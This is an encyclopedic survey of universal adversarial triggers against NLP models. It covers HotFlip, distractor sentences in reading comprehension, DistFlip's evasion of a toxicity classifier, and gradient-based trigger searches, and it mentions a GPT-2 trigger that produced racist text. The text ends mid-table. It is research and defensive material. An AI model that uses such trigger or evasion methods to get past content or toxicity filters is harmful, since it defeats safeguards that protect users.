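# Universal adversarial triggers in language processing models, 2017–2020

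## Adversarial inputs for text models: the terms and the starting point

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed sequence of words or characters that pushes a text model towards a chosen wrong output, whatever text it accompanies. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) defined the term in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. One of their triggers is "zoning tapping fiennes", a phrase with no particular meaning that was found by a computer search. When it is added to the start of favourable film reviews, a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative usually labels them negative.

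Between 2017 and 2020 researchers found such sequences for classifiers, question-answering models, the language model GPT-2 and commercial translation services. The attacker in these experiments adds text to an input and leaves the model and its training data alone. (Security researchers also use "trigger" for a phrase that someone plants in training data so that the finished model reacts to it later. That is a different attack.)

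### Terms

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a classifier to label film reviews positive or negative in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). One review in their data read "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." Before a model can process text, software splits it into *tokens*, which may be characters, words or pieces of words. In this study the tokens were words, such as "I", "wouldn't" and "rent". The model then represents each token with an *embedding*, a vector of numbers. Papernot and colleagues used 128 numbers per word and a dictionary of 10,000 common words, with one catch-all entry for everything else.

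The *loss* is a number that usually measures how far the model's output is from a given label or text. The standard loss for a classifier is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the label. If the classifier gives the rental sentence a 90% probability of being negative, the loss is about 0.11 for the label "negative" and 2.3 for "positive". Training lowers the loss for correct labels, while an attacker raises it or lowers the loss for a wrong label.

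The *gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the input representation changes. The word "I" has 128 gradient values, one for each number in its embedding. If the fifth of them is −2, raising the fifth number by 0.01 lowers the loss by roughly 0.02. (Training uses gradients too, but with respect to the model's own parameters.)

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Papernot and colleagues made one by replacing "I" with "Excellent" in the rental sentence, which the classifier then labelled positive. An *untargeted* attack accepts any wrong output, while a *targeted* attack aims for a specific one. The two differ only when there are more than two labels. For example, a model might judge whether "a man is asleep" follows from another sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. If "follows" is correct,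 an untargeted attack succeeds with either of the other labels, while a targeted one might need "contradicts".

With *white-box* access, the attacker can compute the model's gradients, as Papernot and colleagues could for a network they had trained themselves. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees the model's outputs at most. An attack *transfers* if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was optimised on. In *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) submitted the "Excellent" sentence to a commercial sentiment service from ParallelDots, and the label changed from negative to positive. This is weak evidence of transfer, because it is only one sentence and any sentiment model is likely to treat "excellent" as praise.

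An attack is *universal*, or input-agnostic, if the attacker uses one fixed alteration for any input from a dataset. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is the same for every positive review. Wallace and colleagues define the aim of a universal targeted attack as an average over the data. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for the trigger $s$ that achieves

$$\min_{s} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(s + x_i),\, y^{*}\big)$$

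where $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the inputs, $s + x_i$ is the trigger followed by one of them, $f$ is the model, $y^{*}$ the wrong label and $L$ the loss. The attacker wants the tokens that make the loss for the wrong label as small as possible on average. An average leaves room for failures: a trigger that flips 70 reviews out of 100 has an *attack success rate* of 70%. Studies count success in different ways, so their percentages are seldom directly comparable.

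### The models under attack

Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network processes a sentence one token at a time and carries a running state from each token to the next. An LSTM adds a memory cell that helps it keep or discard information from earlier in the sequence.

Many of the recurrent networks in later experiments start from ready-made word vectors. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced word2vec in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. It learns vectors from large amounts of text so that similar words get similar numbers. GloVe is another widely used set. Both give each word a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan". Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. It computes each word's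 vector from the whole sentence, using an LSTM that runs in both directions. This complicates attacks because changing one word also changes the vectors of its neighbours.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. It generates text by picking one token, adding it to the text, and repeating the step. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in web text and did not later train it to refuse harmful requests. Because GPT-2 outputs text instead of a label, an attack on it tries to change the kind of text it generates. The best-known trigger made it produce racist text.

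### Why words cannot be nudged

By 2016, the standard attacks on image classifiers computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, then moved each pixel slightly in the direction that raised the loss. Because pixel values are numbers, the result was still a valid image, and it looked unchanged to a person.

Applying the same step to the embedding of "I" produces 128 numbers that match no word in the dictionary, so the attacker can't type the result and has to swap whole tokens instead. With a 10,000-word dictionary, the ten-word rental sentence allows about 100,000 single swaps and several billion pairs. Gradients still help the attacker decide which swaps to try, and HotFlip, a method from 2018, uses them to score every swap. But gradients describe the effect of small changes to an embedding, and replacing one word with another is seldom a small change.

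The other difficulty is that a small edit can change a text's meaning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, point out that adding the single word "not" can do this. If an attacker turns "a good film" into "not a good film" and the classifier switches to negative, the classifier is right. Image researchers limit the size of a change with a distance measure, but Wang and colleagues note that such measures do not carry over to text. Counting altered words, for example, gives the same distance whether a word is replaced with a synonym or an antonym.

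Papernot and colleagues dealt with the first difficulty and left the second mostly unresolved. For a chosen word, they computed how the network's output depended on each of the 128 numbers in its embedding and kept only the signs, which give a direction that makes the current label less likely. They then searched the dictionary for the word whose offset from the current word was closest to that direction, swapped it in, and moved on to other words until the label changed. The method changed the label of all 2,000 reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words.

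The researchers had trained the network on those reviews. Before the attack, it classified all of them correctly but only 78.21% of unseen reviews, and the paper gives no attack results for the unseen ones. The researchers did not ask people whether the altered reviews still read as negative. The attack also produced ungrammatical text, such as "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", a problem they left to future work. It required white-box access to the network and a separate search for each review.

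### Adding a sentence instead of changing one

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided changing the meaning of the original text by leaving it intact and appending a sentence. They used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a stretch of words in the paragraph. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph was John Elway. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," BiDAF, a strong model at the time, answered "Jeff Dean".

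Their main method, AddSent, builds the distractor from the question. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with nearby words in GloVe space, so that the new sentence is about something else. It inserts a fake answer of the right type and turns the question into a statement. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard sentences that contradict the true answer. The attacker then tries the surviving sentences, up to five, on the model and keeps the most damaging one. The average F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) of sixteen published models on 1,000 sampled questions fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

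AddOneSent drops the last step and appends one of the approved sentences at random. It needs no access to the model or to any training data, yet the same sixteen models still averaged about 46.6. It also gives a fairer comparison with people, whose score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. Human scores fell to 79.5 under AddSent, but AddSent takes the worst of several attempts and so also counts ordinary human mistakes.

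Jia and Liang interpreted the result as the reverse of the problem with image classifiers, which are too sensitive to changes that don't affect meaning. These reading models were too stable, because they failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. A model can often perform well using such cues, and sometimes the cue is a *dataset artefact*, an accidental link between words and labels. For example, if every bad review in a dataset happened to name the same actor, a classifier could learn the name and ignore the rest of the review.

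A third method, AddAny, adds words without requiring them to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and repeatedly replaces them with words from the question or twenty other common words to lower the expected F1 score. Jia and Liang ran it on four models, and the average F1 score fell from 75.7 to 6.7. The search uses the model's answer probabilities but not its gradients, and can take thousands of queries per question.

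The gibberish transferred to other models less well than the grammatical sentences did. A search that fits one model closely can find weaknesses that other models don't share. Word sequences optimised against the single BiDAF model reduced its F1 to 4.8, but two versions of another model, Match-LSTM, still scored 58.4 and 60.5 on them. AddSent sentences chosen against one of the four models reduced the others' F1 to between 31.6 and 40.3.

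Training on the distractors helped only against distractors that followed the same pattern. Retraining BiDAF with AddSent-style sentences raised its score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4, but the retrained model scored 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and changed the set of fake answers.

None of these attacks is universal. Even AddOneSent, which ignores the model, writes a new sentence for each question.

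### One perturbation for most images

The first universal attack of the kind that Wallace and colleagues later adapted to text came from image classification. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern of pixel changes $v$ that would alter a classifier's label for most natural images. Writing $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label of image $x$, they required

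$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\left(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

The first condition keeps the pattern small. The second sets the share of images, drawn from the distribution $\mu$, whose label must change.

Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that pushes the image over the classifier's decision boundary, adds this to the pattern, and shrinks the total to the size limit if necessary. It repeats passes through the set until enough labels change.

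The patterns, computed from 10,000 images, changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 other images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. They changed no pixel value by more than 10, while the largest value in an average image is about 250. On one network, a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, changed the labels of over 30% of unseen images. The patterns also transferred between networks. The one computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of the other five, though the figure was about 40% for some other pairs.

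These percentages count changed labels, including those of images that the network had already misclassified. The attack was also untargeted, so although many images ended up under a few dominant labels, no one had chosen those labels. Targeted versions followed. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) shows patterns aimed at the class "sea lion" in which a person can make out something like a sea lion. According to the survey, the pattern has features of its own, strong enough that the network treats the underlying image almost as noise.

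An attacker has to find a universal trigger only once and can then reuse it on other inputs. The search may require gradients, data and computing time. Wallace and colleagues name two advantages of universal attacks. The attacker needs no access to the target model when using the trigger, and anyone can copy a published trigger, including people who could never have found one. If triggers transfer between models, the search doesn't need the target model either, because the attacker can run it on their own model trained on similar data. AddAny has neither of the two advantages, since it must query the target model many times for every new question.

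### Rules that apply to many sentences

Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to a universal attack on text, though they wanted a debugging tool. Treating the model as a black box, they looked for replacement rules that change its output but preserve the meaning of the text. Their program produces paraphrases by translating a sentence into other languages and back. It uses *beam search*, which keeps several of the best partial solutions at each step. When a paraphrase changes the model's prediction, the program turns the difference into candidate rules, such as "replace *movie* with *film*". It discards rules that too often alter the meaning and selects a varied set from the rest.

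A single rule typically flipped between 1% and 4% of a model's correct predictions. Doubling the question mark at the end of a question, for example, flipped 3% for a reading comprehension model. Sets of rules flipped more. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate-level training in the field to write up to ten rules each and then vet the program's rules. In a task of answering questions about images, the experts' own rules flipped 3.0% of correct predictions, while the program's rules that they accepted flipped 14.2%. In sentiment analysis, the figures were 3.3% and 10.9%. Retraining on altered examples cut the error rate on rule-altered inputs from 12.6% in both tasks to 1.4% in the image task and 3.4% in sentiment analysis.

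A rule can affect only inputs that contain its pattern. Changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2% of correct predictions in the image task, but it cannot change a question that does not contain the word "color". Wallace and colleagues contrast this with their own triggers, which can be attached to the beginning or end of any text and so do not depend on finding a particular word in the input.

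## HotFlip: choosing character swaps by gradient

Ribeiro and colleagues had to run the model on every paraphrase they wanted to test. With white-box access, an attacker can instead estimate the effect of every possible swap from one gradient computation. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this for text. Ebrahimi and colleagues released the paper in December 2017 and presented it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2018. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists universal adversarial triggers among the methods that build on HotFlip.

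HotFlip itself alters one text at a time. Its main target is a classifier that processes individual characters, so a token here is a letter, digit or punctuation mark. In one example, a news item said that Soweto was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier labeled it "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label it "Science/Technology" with 95% confidence.

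### Scoring a single swap

The input to a character-level model is a series of *one-hot* vectors, one for each character. A one-hot vector has an entry for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol present and a 0 for the others. If the alphabet were a, b, c and d, the letter "a" would be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "c" would be (0, 0, 1, 0). To replace "a" with "c", the attacker subtracts 1 from the first entry and adds 1 to the third, so the swap is also a vector, (−1, 0, 1, 0).

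The gradient has a value for every entry, including those that are currently 0. Each position in the text thus has one gradient value for each symbol that could stand there. Multiplying the gradient by the swap vector removes everything except two terms:

$$\text{estimated change in loss} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Here $J$ is the loss for the correct label, $x_i$ is the one-hot vector at position $i$, $a$ is the current symbol, and $b$ is its replacement. The attack is untargeted, so the attacker wants the swap that raises this loss the most.

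Suppose the current letter at one position has a gradient of 0.2 and a possible replacement has 1.5, so the estimated gain from the swap is 1.3. At another position, the replacement also has a fairly high gradient, 1.1, but the current letter has 0.9, so the estimated gain is only 0.2. HotFlip makes the first swap because its estimated gain is larger.

The same score works with embeddings. A model looks up a symbol's embedding by multiplying its one-hot vector by a table, so the estimate equals $(e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}J$, the dot product of the difference between the two embeddings and the gradient at that position. This form is convenient for large vocabularies of words or word pieces, and it is still in use. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, to pick token replacements that make a model's output less useful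 for training another model.

### Insertions, deletions and several edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion as a chain of swaps. Suppose the model stores "cat" with an empty slot after it. To get "cart", the attacker swaps "t" for "r" in the third slot and the blank for "t" in the fourth. The estimated effect of the insertion is the sum of the estimated effects of the two swaps. A deletion shifts the remaining letters left instead. Long chains would tend to score higher just because they have more terms, so the researchers divide the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of swaps in the chain.

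One edit often isn't enough to change the label, so HotFlip uses beam search to find a sequence of edits. It computes fresh gradients for each partly edited text it has kept and scores every possible next edit. It scores a sequence by summing the estimates for its edits, each computed on the text after the previous edit.

HotFlip runs the model far fewer times than an attacker who tests every swap. A *forward pass* runs the model on a text and gives the loss, while a *backward pass* computes the gradients. With a beam of 10 and five edits, HotFlip needs about 50 of each. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, testing every swap on the model would take 10 × 5 × 200 × 70 = 700,000 forward passes.

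### Why the estimate can be wrong

Gradient estimates are reliable only for small changes. A swap changes one entry from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0, and the loss may not rise at the same rate throughout. In the invented example, HotFlip would pick the swap with an estimated gain of 1.3 over the one with an estimated gain of 0.2, but the first might actually add 0.3 to the loss and the second 0.6.

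Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, checked the estimate on a model that translates from German to English. They made the most promising swap in every word of each test sentence and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, which they considered good enough for ranking edits. But they compared totals for whole sentences, and longer sentences may well have larger totals on both measures. The correlation doesn't directly measure how well the estimate ranks different swaps within the same sentence, which is what an attacker needs.

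*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) used the same kind of gradient estimate to attack document search systems, choosing tokens from a vocabulary far larger than an alphabet. The gradient ranked the best token first only 9% of the time, but ranked it in the top ten 58% of the time. This is a good reason to use the gradient to make a shortlist and then run the model on each candidate, as several attacks after HotFlip do.

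### The news experiment

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a dataset of 120,000 training and 7,600 test articles in four equal classes: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Their classifier combined a network that detects short character patterns with an LSTM and mislabelled 8.27% of unaltered test articles. They attacked a tenth of the test set, using beam search with a width of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters in an article. They barred edits that produced another word in the vocabulary, because a real word is more likely to change the meaning than a typo is.

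The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even counting only wrong labels with at least 0.9 confidence. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character text. About 80% of the edits were swaps, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one. A greedy search, which keeps only the best text at each step, did less well, especially at high confidence. Random character changes made without gradients also did worse.

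The changes affected people much less than the classifier. The researchers took 600 articles that the classifier had labelled correctly and altered half of them so that it mislabelled them. At least three crowdworkers labelled each article. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean articles and 85.71% on the altered ones. Readers may well have noticed the typos, but they could still tell what an article was about.

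A word-level model replaces a misspelled word with its catch-all entry for unknown words, but a character-level model computes a vector for any string. Changing one letter can move that vector a long way. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest word was "moral". When they changed "talk" to "taln", the nearest word was "tall".

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that HotFlip's character gradients exist only in models that process characters. Many later models split text into word pieces, and a single typo can change how a word splits. They therefore used no gradients, instead selecting promising positions by trial and testing character edits there on the model. They fooled an AG News classifier based on BERT, a widely used word-piece model, on 98.51% of articles with an average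 of 3.68 edits.

Some recent large language models tolerate a surprising amount of noise that isn't optimised against them. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted a randomly chosen invisible character after every character of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, but the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 95.6% to 57.5%.

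### Training on altered articles

HotFlip is fast enough that Ebrahimi and colleagues could generate altered articles while training a classifier and add them, correctly labelled, to its training data, a method called *adversarial training*. They compared this method with random character swaps and with small amounts of noise in the character embeddings by attacking each classifier with HotFlip swaps.

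| Added during training | Errors on unaltered articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip training helped the most and even slightly improved accuracy on unaltered articles, but the attack still succeeded 69.32% of the time. The researchers attribute this mainly to the classifier having trained against a weaker attack than the one it later faced. To save time in training, they computed the gradients once per article and made all the swaps together, up to 20% of the characters. The attacker in the final test used beam search and recomputed the gradients after every edit. The experiment left out insertions and deletions, which take much longer to score, so the success rate is for swaps alone.

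Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that spelling correction, a possible alternative defense, works only against an attacker who respects strict limits on which edits to make. Relaxing just one of those limits could raise attack success from 0.96% to 98.09%.

Another approach is to prove that no small edit can change the label. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) bound how far one character edit can move the scores of a simple convolutional classifier. On AG News, they could guarantee a correct label for 38.80% of articles after any single edit and for 13.93% after any two. The true shares may be higher, since the method can fail to certify a safe article. But HotFlip typically makes more than two edits, so these guarantees cover only a small share of its attacks.

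### Why swapping words is harder

The formula also applies to words, with one entry in each one-hot vector for every word in the vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a sentiment classifier for sentences from film reviews. The best-scoring word swap may change the sentence's actual sentiment, as replacing "good" with "bad" would.

HotFlip therefore allowed a word swap only if the two words had similar embeddings (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and the same part of speech. It also ruled out changes to very common words such as "the" and swaps between forms of the same word. Under these rules, it found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the label of a negative review that called "enigma" a good name for a film.

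The 2% reflects how little an attacker can do with near-synonyms, not how robust word-level classifiers are. Papernot and colleagues, who had no such restriction, changed the label of every review they attacked. Looser restrictions allow more successes, but many of those successes are invalid. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a 2023 attack whose own designers found that 56.5% of its altered sentences had changed meaning.

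Adding text avoids much of this. A word added at the start of a review does not have to resemble any word in the review, so the attacker can consider almost the whole vocabulary for each added position. The original review also stays intact, as the paragraphs did in Jia and Liang's experiments. The attacker still has to avoid additions that express a real opinion, since putting "terrible film" in front of a favourable review would change the overall meaning. Wallace and colleagues later applied the HotFlip score to added words and averaged the gradient over many inputs.

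### Choosing a wrong translation

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou extended the method to translation models that process characters. They cite a 2017 case in which Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had confused two words that differ by one character. A mistranslation like this is far more useful to an attacker than a garbled sentence.

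They trained their own models on transcripts of TED talks to translate from French, German and Czech into English. In the untargeted attack, the attacker changes every word of a sentence once. Translation quality is usually measured by BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. The French model scored 37.54 on unaltered text in a separate test. One random swap in each word reduced BLEU to 6.98, and the models were so fragile that choosing the swaps by gradient made little further difference, reducing it to 4.27.

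Gradients mattered more when the attacker wanted to remove a specific word from the translation and leave the rest alone. To do this, the attacker raises the loss for that word only. Successful attacks with gradients needed an average of 1.5 to 1.9 character changes, depending on the language, compared with 5.3 to 7.7 for random changes. They also used about a quarter as many queries, although the extra backward passes made the running times similar.

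The hardest task was to replace a word in the translation with a chosen one. The attacker lowers the loss for the new word, using beam search with a width of five and a better score than the original HotFlip's. The new score adds an estimate for the next edit to the true loss so far, whereas the original adds up estimates for all the edits. In one German sentence, the attack changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and "therapist" became "psychopath" in the translation.

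In that task the researchers usually aimed for the model's second choice for the word. When they aimed for its hundredth choice, the success rate fell by a factor of more than ten and the edits became much heavier. To change the translation from "competition" to "throwaway", the attack replaced "Wettbewerb" with "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no German reader would recognise. The researchers did not test whether people could still read the altered sentences, so the reassuring result from the news experiment cannot be extended to this task.

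Adversarial training took three times as long as normal training. It raised the French model's BLEU under attack from 5.36 to 31.94, with almost no loss on clean text. The recovery looks far better than on AG News, but the test was easier because the attacker changed all the words at once, as in training, and did not use beam search. Under heavy random noise, the same model scored only 7.78 BLEU, but adding random and natural typos to the training mix raised that to 34.42.

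### Imitating HotFlip without gradients

HotFlip needs the gradients of the model it attacks, and it starts from scratch on every text. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DistFlip to imitate HotFlip. The name comes from *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of another model or procedure.

They first trained their own classifier on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions to recognise toxic language. They then ran HotFlip on each of 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier's probability for "toxic" fell below 0.15. Each swap became a training example consisting of the text before the swap, the position HotFlip chose and the new character. From tens of thousands of these examples, DistFlip learned to predict the position and the character from the text alone, so it needs neither gradients nor queries to choose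 a swap.

On the researchers' own classifier, the best version of DistFlip needed an average of 5.05 swaps to change a label, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of 10 and 56 for random swaps. It was 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip, depending on the beam size. Gil and colleagues also built a slower version of HotFlip that uses gradients to discard weak swaps and runs the classifier on the rest. This version needed only 3.2 swaps but took 108 times as long as DistFlip. The lower count suggests that errors in the gradient-based estimate led standard HotFlip to make some extra swaps.

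They then tested Perspective, a Google service that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, without access to its underlying model. They used DistFlip to alter 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer classified them as toxic, then submitted the results to Perspective. In 42% of cases Perspective's label changed, after an average of five swaps per comment.

That figure includes comments that moved only from "toxic" (above 0.7) to "uncertain" (0.3 to 0.7). The average probability fell from 0.9 to 0.67, just below the "toxic" threshold. In a separate example, changing "die" to "dke" in "to be driven away and die" lowered the probability from 0.82 to 0.32, which is still "uncertain". The changes barely affected human annotators, who judged 89.8% of the original toxic comments and 87.6% of the altered ones to be toxic, though the altered comments in this check came from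 a different version of DistFlip.

The two classifiers had probably learned from similar text, which may partly explain the transfer. Google's parent company released the Wikipedia comments that Gil and colleagues used, and Perspective grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Nobody can repeat the test on the same model, because Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, retrained Perspective over the years without keeping numbered versions. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of the service.

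## Two searches for word sequences that mislead a classifier on any text

HotFlip starts a new search for every text. In 2019, two groups used gradients to search for words that an attacker could add, unchanged, to any text in a dataset. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented one method in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* at ICASSP, a signal processing conference. Two of the four researchers had worked on the universal image perturbations of 2016 and now looked for an equivalent in text. Wallace and colleagues presented the other at EMNLP, a language processing conference, and describe the two projects as parallel work.

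Both methods look for words that work well on average over a dataset. Wallace and colleagues minimise the average loss for a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. Behjati and colleagues use the same objective for targeted attacks, but they also define an untargeted version, which maximises the average loss for the correct labels:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(X)}\big[L(l, f(x'))\big]$$

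Here $x$ is a text from the distribution $P(X)$, $l$ is its correct label, and $x'$ is the text with the word sequence $w$ inserted. The attacker estimates the average over the distribution, $\mathbb{E}$, from the available texts. The words can go anywhere in the text, although most of the experiments put them at the start.

### Taking a step and snapping to a word

Behjati and colleagues start with random words and insert them into a text. They compute the gradient for each inserted word and move the word's embedding a step in that direction, or in the opposite direction for a targeted attack. The new vector almost never belongs to a real word, so they replace it with the vocabulary vector that points in the most similar direction:

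$$e_i \leftarrow \arg\max_{e' \in \mathcal{V}} \; \cos\big(e',\; e_i + \alpha g_i\big)$$

In this formula, $e_i$ is the current embedding of the $i$-th inserted word, $g_i$ is its gradient, $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the step, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of vocabulary vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The published equation and algorithm both have "argmin" where the formula above has "argmax". "Argmin" would select the word whose vector points furthest from the intended direction. The accompanying text describes a projection to the nearest vector, so "argmin" is almost certainly a misprint.

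The search then moves on to the next text, starting from the words it just chose, and keeps cycling through the data. Papernot and colleagues had also used the gradient to choose a nearby word, but separately for each review.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Wallace and colleagues skip the step into empty space and compare the available words directly. The attacker first chooses the length of the trigger. Longer triggers work better, but shorter ones are less conspicuous. For a three-word trigger, the search starts with "the the the" and attaches it to every text in a batch. It computes the gradient of the loss for the wrong label and averages it over the batch, which gives one average gradient $\bar{g}_i$ for each position in the trigger. It then scores every token in the vocabulary at every position:

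$$\text{score}(e') = (e' - e_i)\cdot \bar{g}_i$$

This is HotFlip's estimate for a single swap, except that it uses the average gradient instead of the gradient for one text. The token with the most negative score is predicted to reduce the average loss the most. Each score takes one dot product, and on every model in the study, scoring the whole vocabulary took less computation than one forward pass.

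Because the estimate can be wrong, the search shortlists the $k$ tokens with the best scores for each position, runs the model on the batch with each of them in place, and keeps the one that gives the lowest actual loss. It goes through the trigger from left to right, then repeats the process with new gradients and another batch.

For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues used a shortlist of 20 candidate words for each position in the trigger. One round of the search for a three-word trigger therefore takes one gradient computation and 60 runs of the model on the batch. Testing every word of a 10,000-word vocabulary at all three positions would take 30,000 runs. In a test with a five-word trigger, checking more candidates on the model greatly improved the attack.

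The method can also use beam search, which helped substantially against question-answering models but little or not at all against classifiers. Wallace and colleagues therefore kept only the best version of the trigger at each step when they added whole words to film reviews. Searches from several random sets of starting words ended with similar losses, which suggests that a classifier has many triggers of about equal strength.

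### An example with two reviews

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that the current trigger word has the vector (0, 0). The attacker wants a classifier to label two favourable reviews negative. The gradient of the loss for "negative" is (1.0, −0.5) on the first review and (0.2, −1.5) on the second, so the average is (0.6, −1.0). The vocabulary offers three other words:

| Word | Vector | Estimated change in loss, first review | Estimated change in loss, second review | Average |
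|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| C | (1, −1) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The average for B, for example, is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × (−1.0) = −0.7. B has the best average even though its estimated effect on the first review is zero. An attacker who cared only about the first review would choose A. In these papers, "universal" means that the attacker uses the same words on every text and accepts that they will have little or no effect on some of them.

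With a shortlist of two, the search would run the classifier on both reviews with A and then with B. If A lowered the average loss more than B, the search would choose A despite its slightly worse score.

With the same numbers, the method of Behjati and colleagues takes a step of size 1 against the average gradient, to (−0.6, 1.0). The cosine between this point and each word is 0.51 for A, 0.54 for B and −0.97 for C, so this method also chooses B, though narrowly. The misprinted "argmin" would choose C, the only word that makes the attack worse on both reviews.

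The algorithm in their paper handles one text at a time, though, so the result can depend on the order of the texts. If the gradients stayed the same after a swap, starting with the first review would lead to A, and the second review would not replace it. Starting with the second review would lead to B, which the first review would not replace. Behjati and colleagues mention that, with small changes, the method works on batches, which would reduce this dependence.

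### Why Wallace and colleagues chose scoring

Wallace and colleagues also tried a version of Behjati and colleagues' step-and-snap method. They took a small step against the gradient and chose the nearest word by straight-line distance instead of by direction. Scoring the vocabulary converged faster, so they used that method in all their experiments.

They do not explain the difference, but the example suggests a reason. A step of size 0.1 from (0, 0) leads to (−0.06, 0.1). The nearest word to that point is still the current one, so the search has computed a gradient without changing the word. A larger step gets away from the current word but may end far from any other, and the closest one may then lie in a rather different direction from the step. Scoring avoids both problems because it directly estimates how much each available word should lower the loss.

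The two methods also treat vector length differently. Doubling A's vector to (−2, 0) would double its score to −1.2 and put it ahead of B, while its cosine would stay at 0.51. Scoring therefore tends to favour words with long vectors. This can be a weakness, because a longer jump takes the estimate further from the point where the gradient is accurate. That is another reason to check the shortlist on the model.

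Wallace and colleagues call their algorithm stronger than that of Behjati and colleagues. Their evidence is that it converged faster than their own variant of the other method. Neither paper compares the final success rates of the two methods on the same classifier.

### One word in front of a news article

Behjati and colleagues ran most of their experiments on AG News, the four-class dataset from the HotFlip experiments. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built it for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, and each class has 1,900 test articles. (Behjati and colleagues give the number of training samples as 3,000, which may be a missing zero, since each class has 30,000.)

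They attacked three kinds of LSTM. The plain version reads the article from start to finish and classifies it from its final state. The averaging version uses the mean of its outputs over all the words. The bidirectional version reads the article in both directions and combines the two final states. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each after an untargeted attack at the start of every article.

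| Words added | Plain LSTM | Averaging LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.42 | 92.80 | 93.23 |
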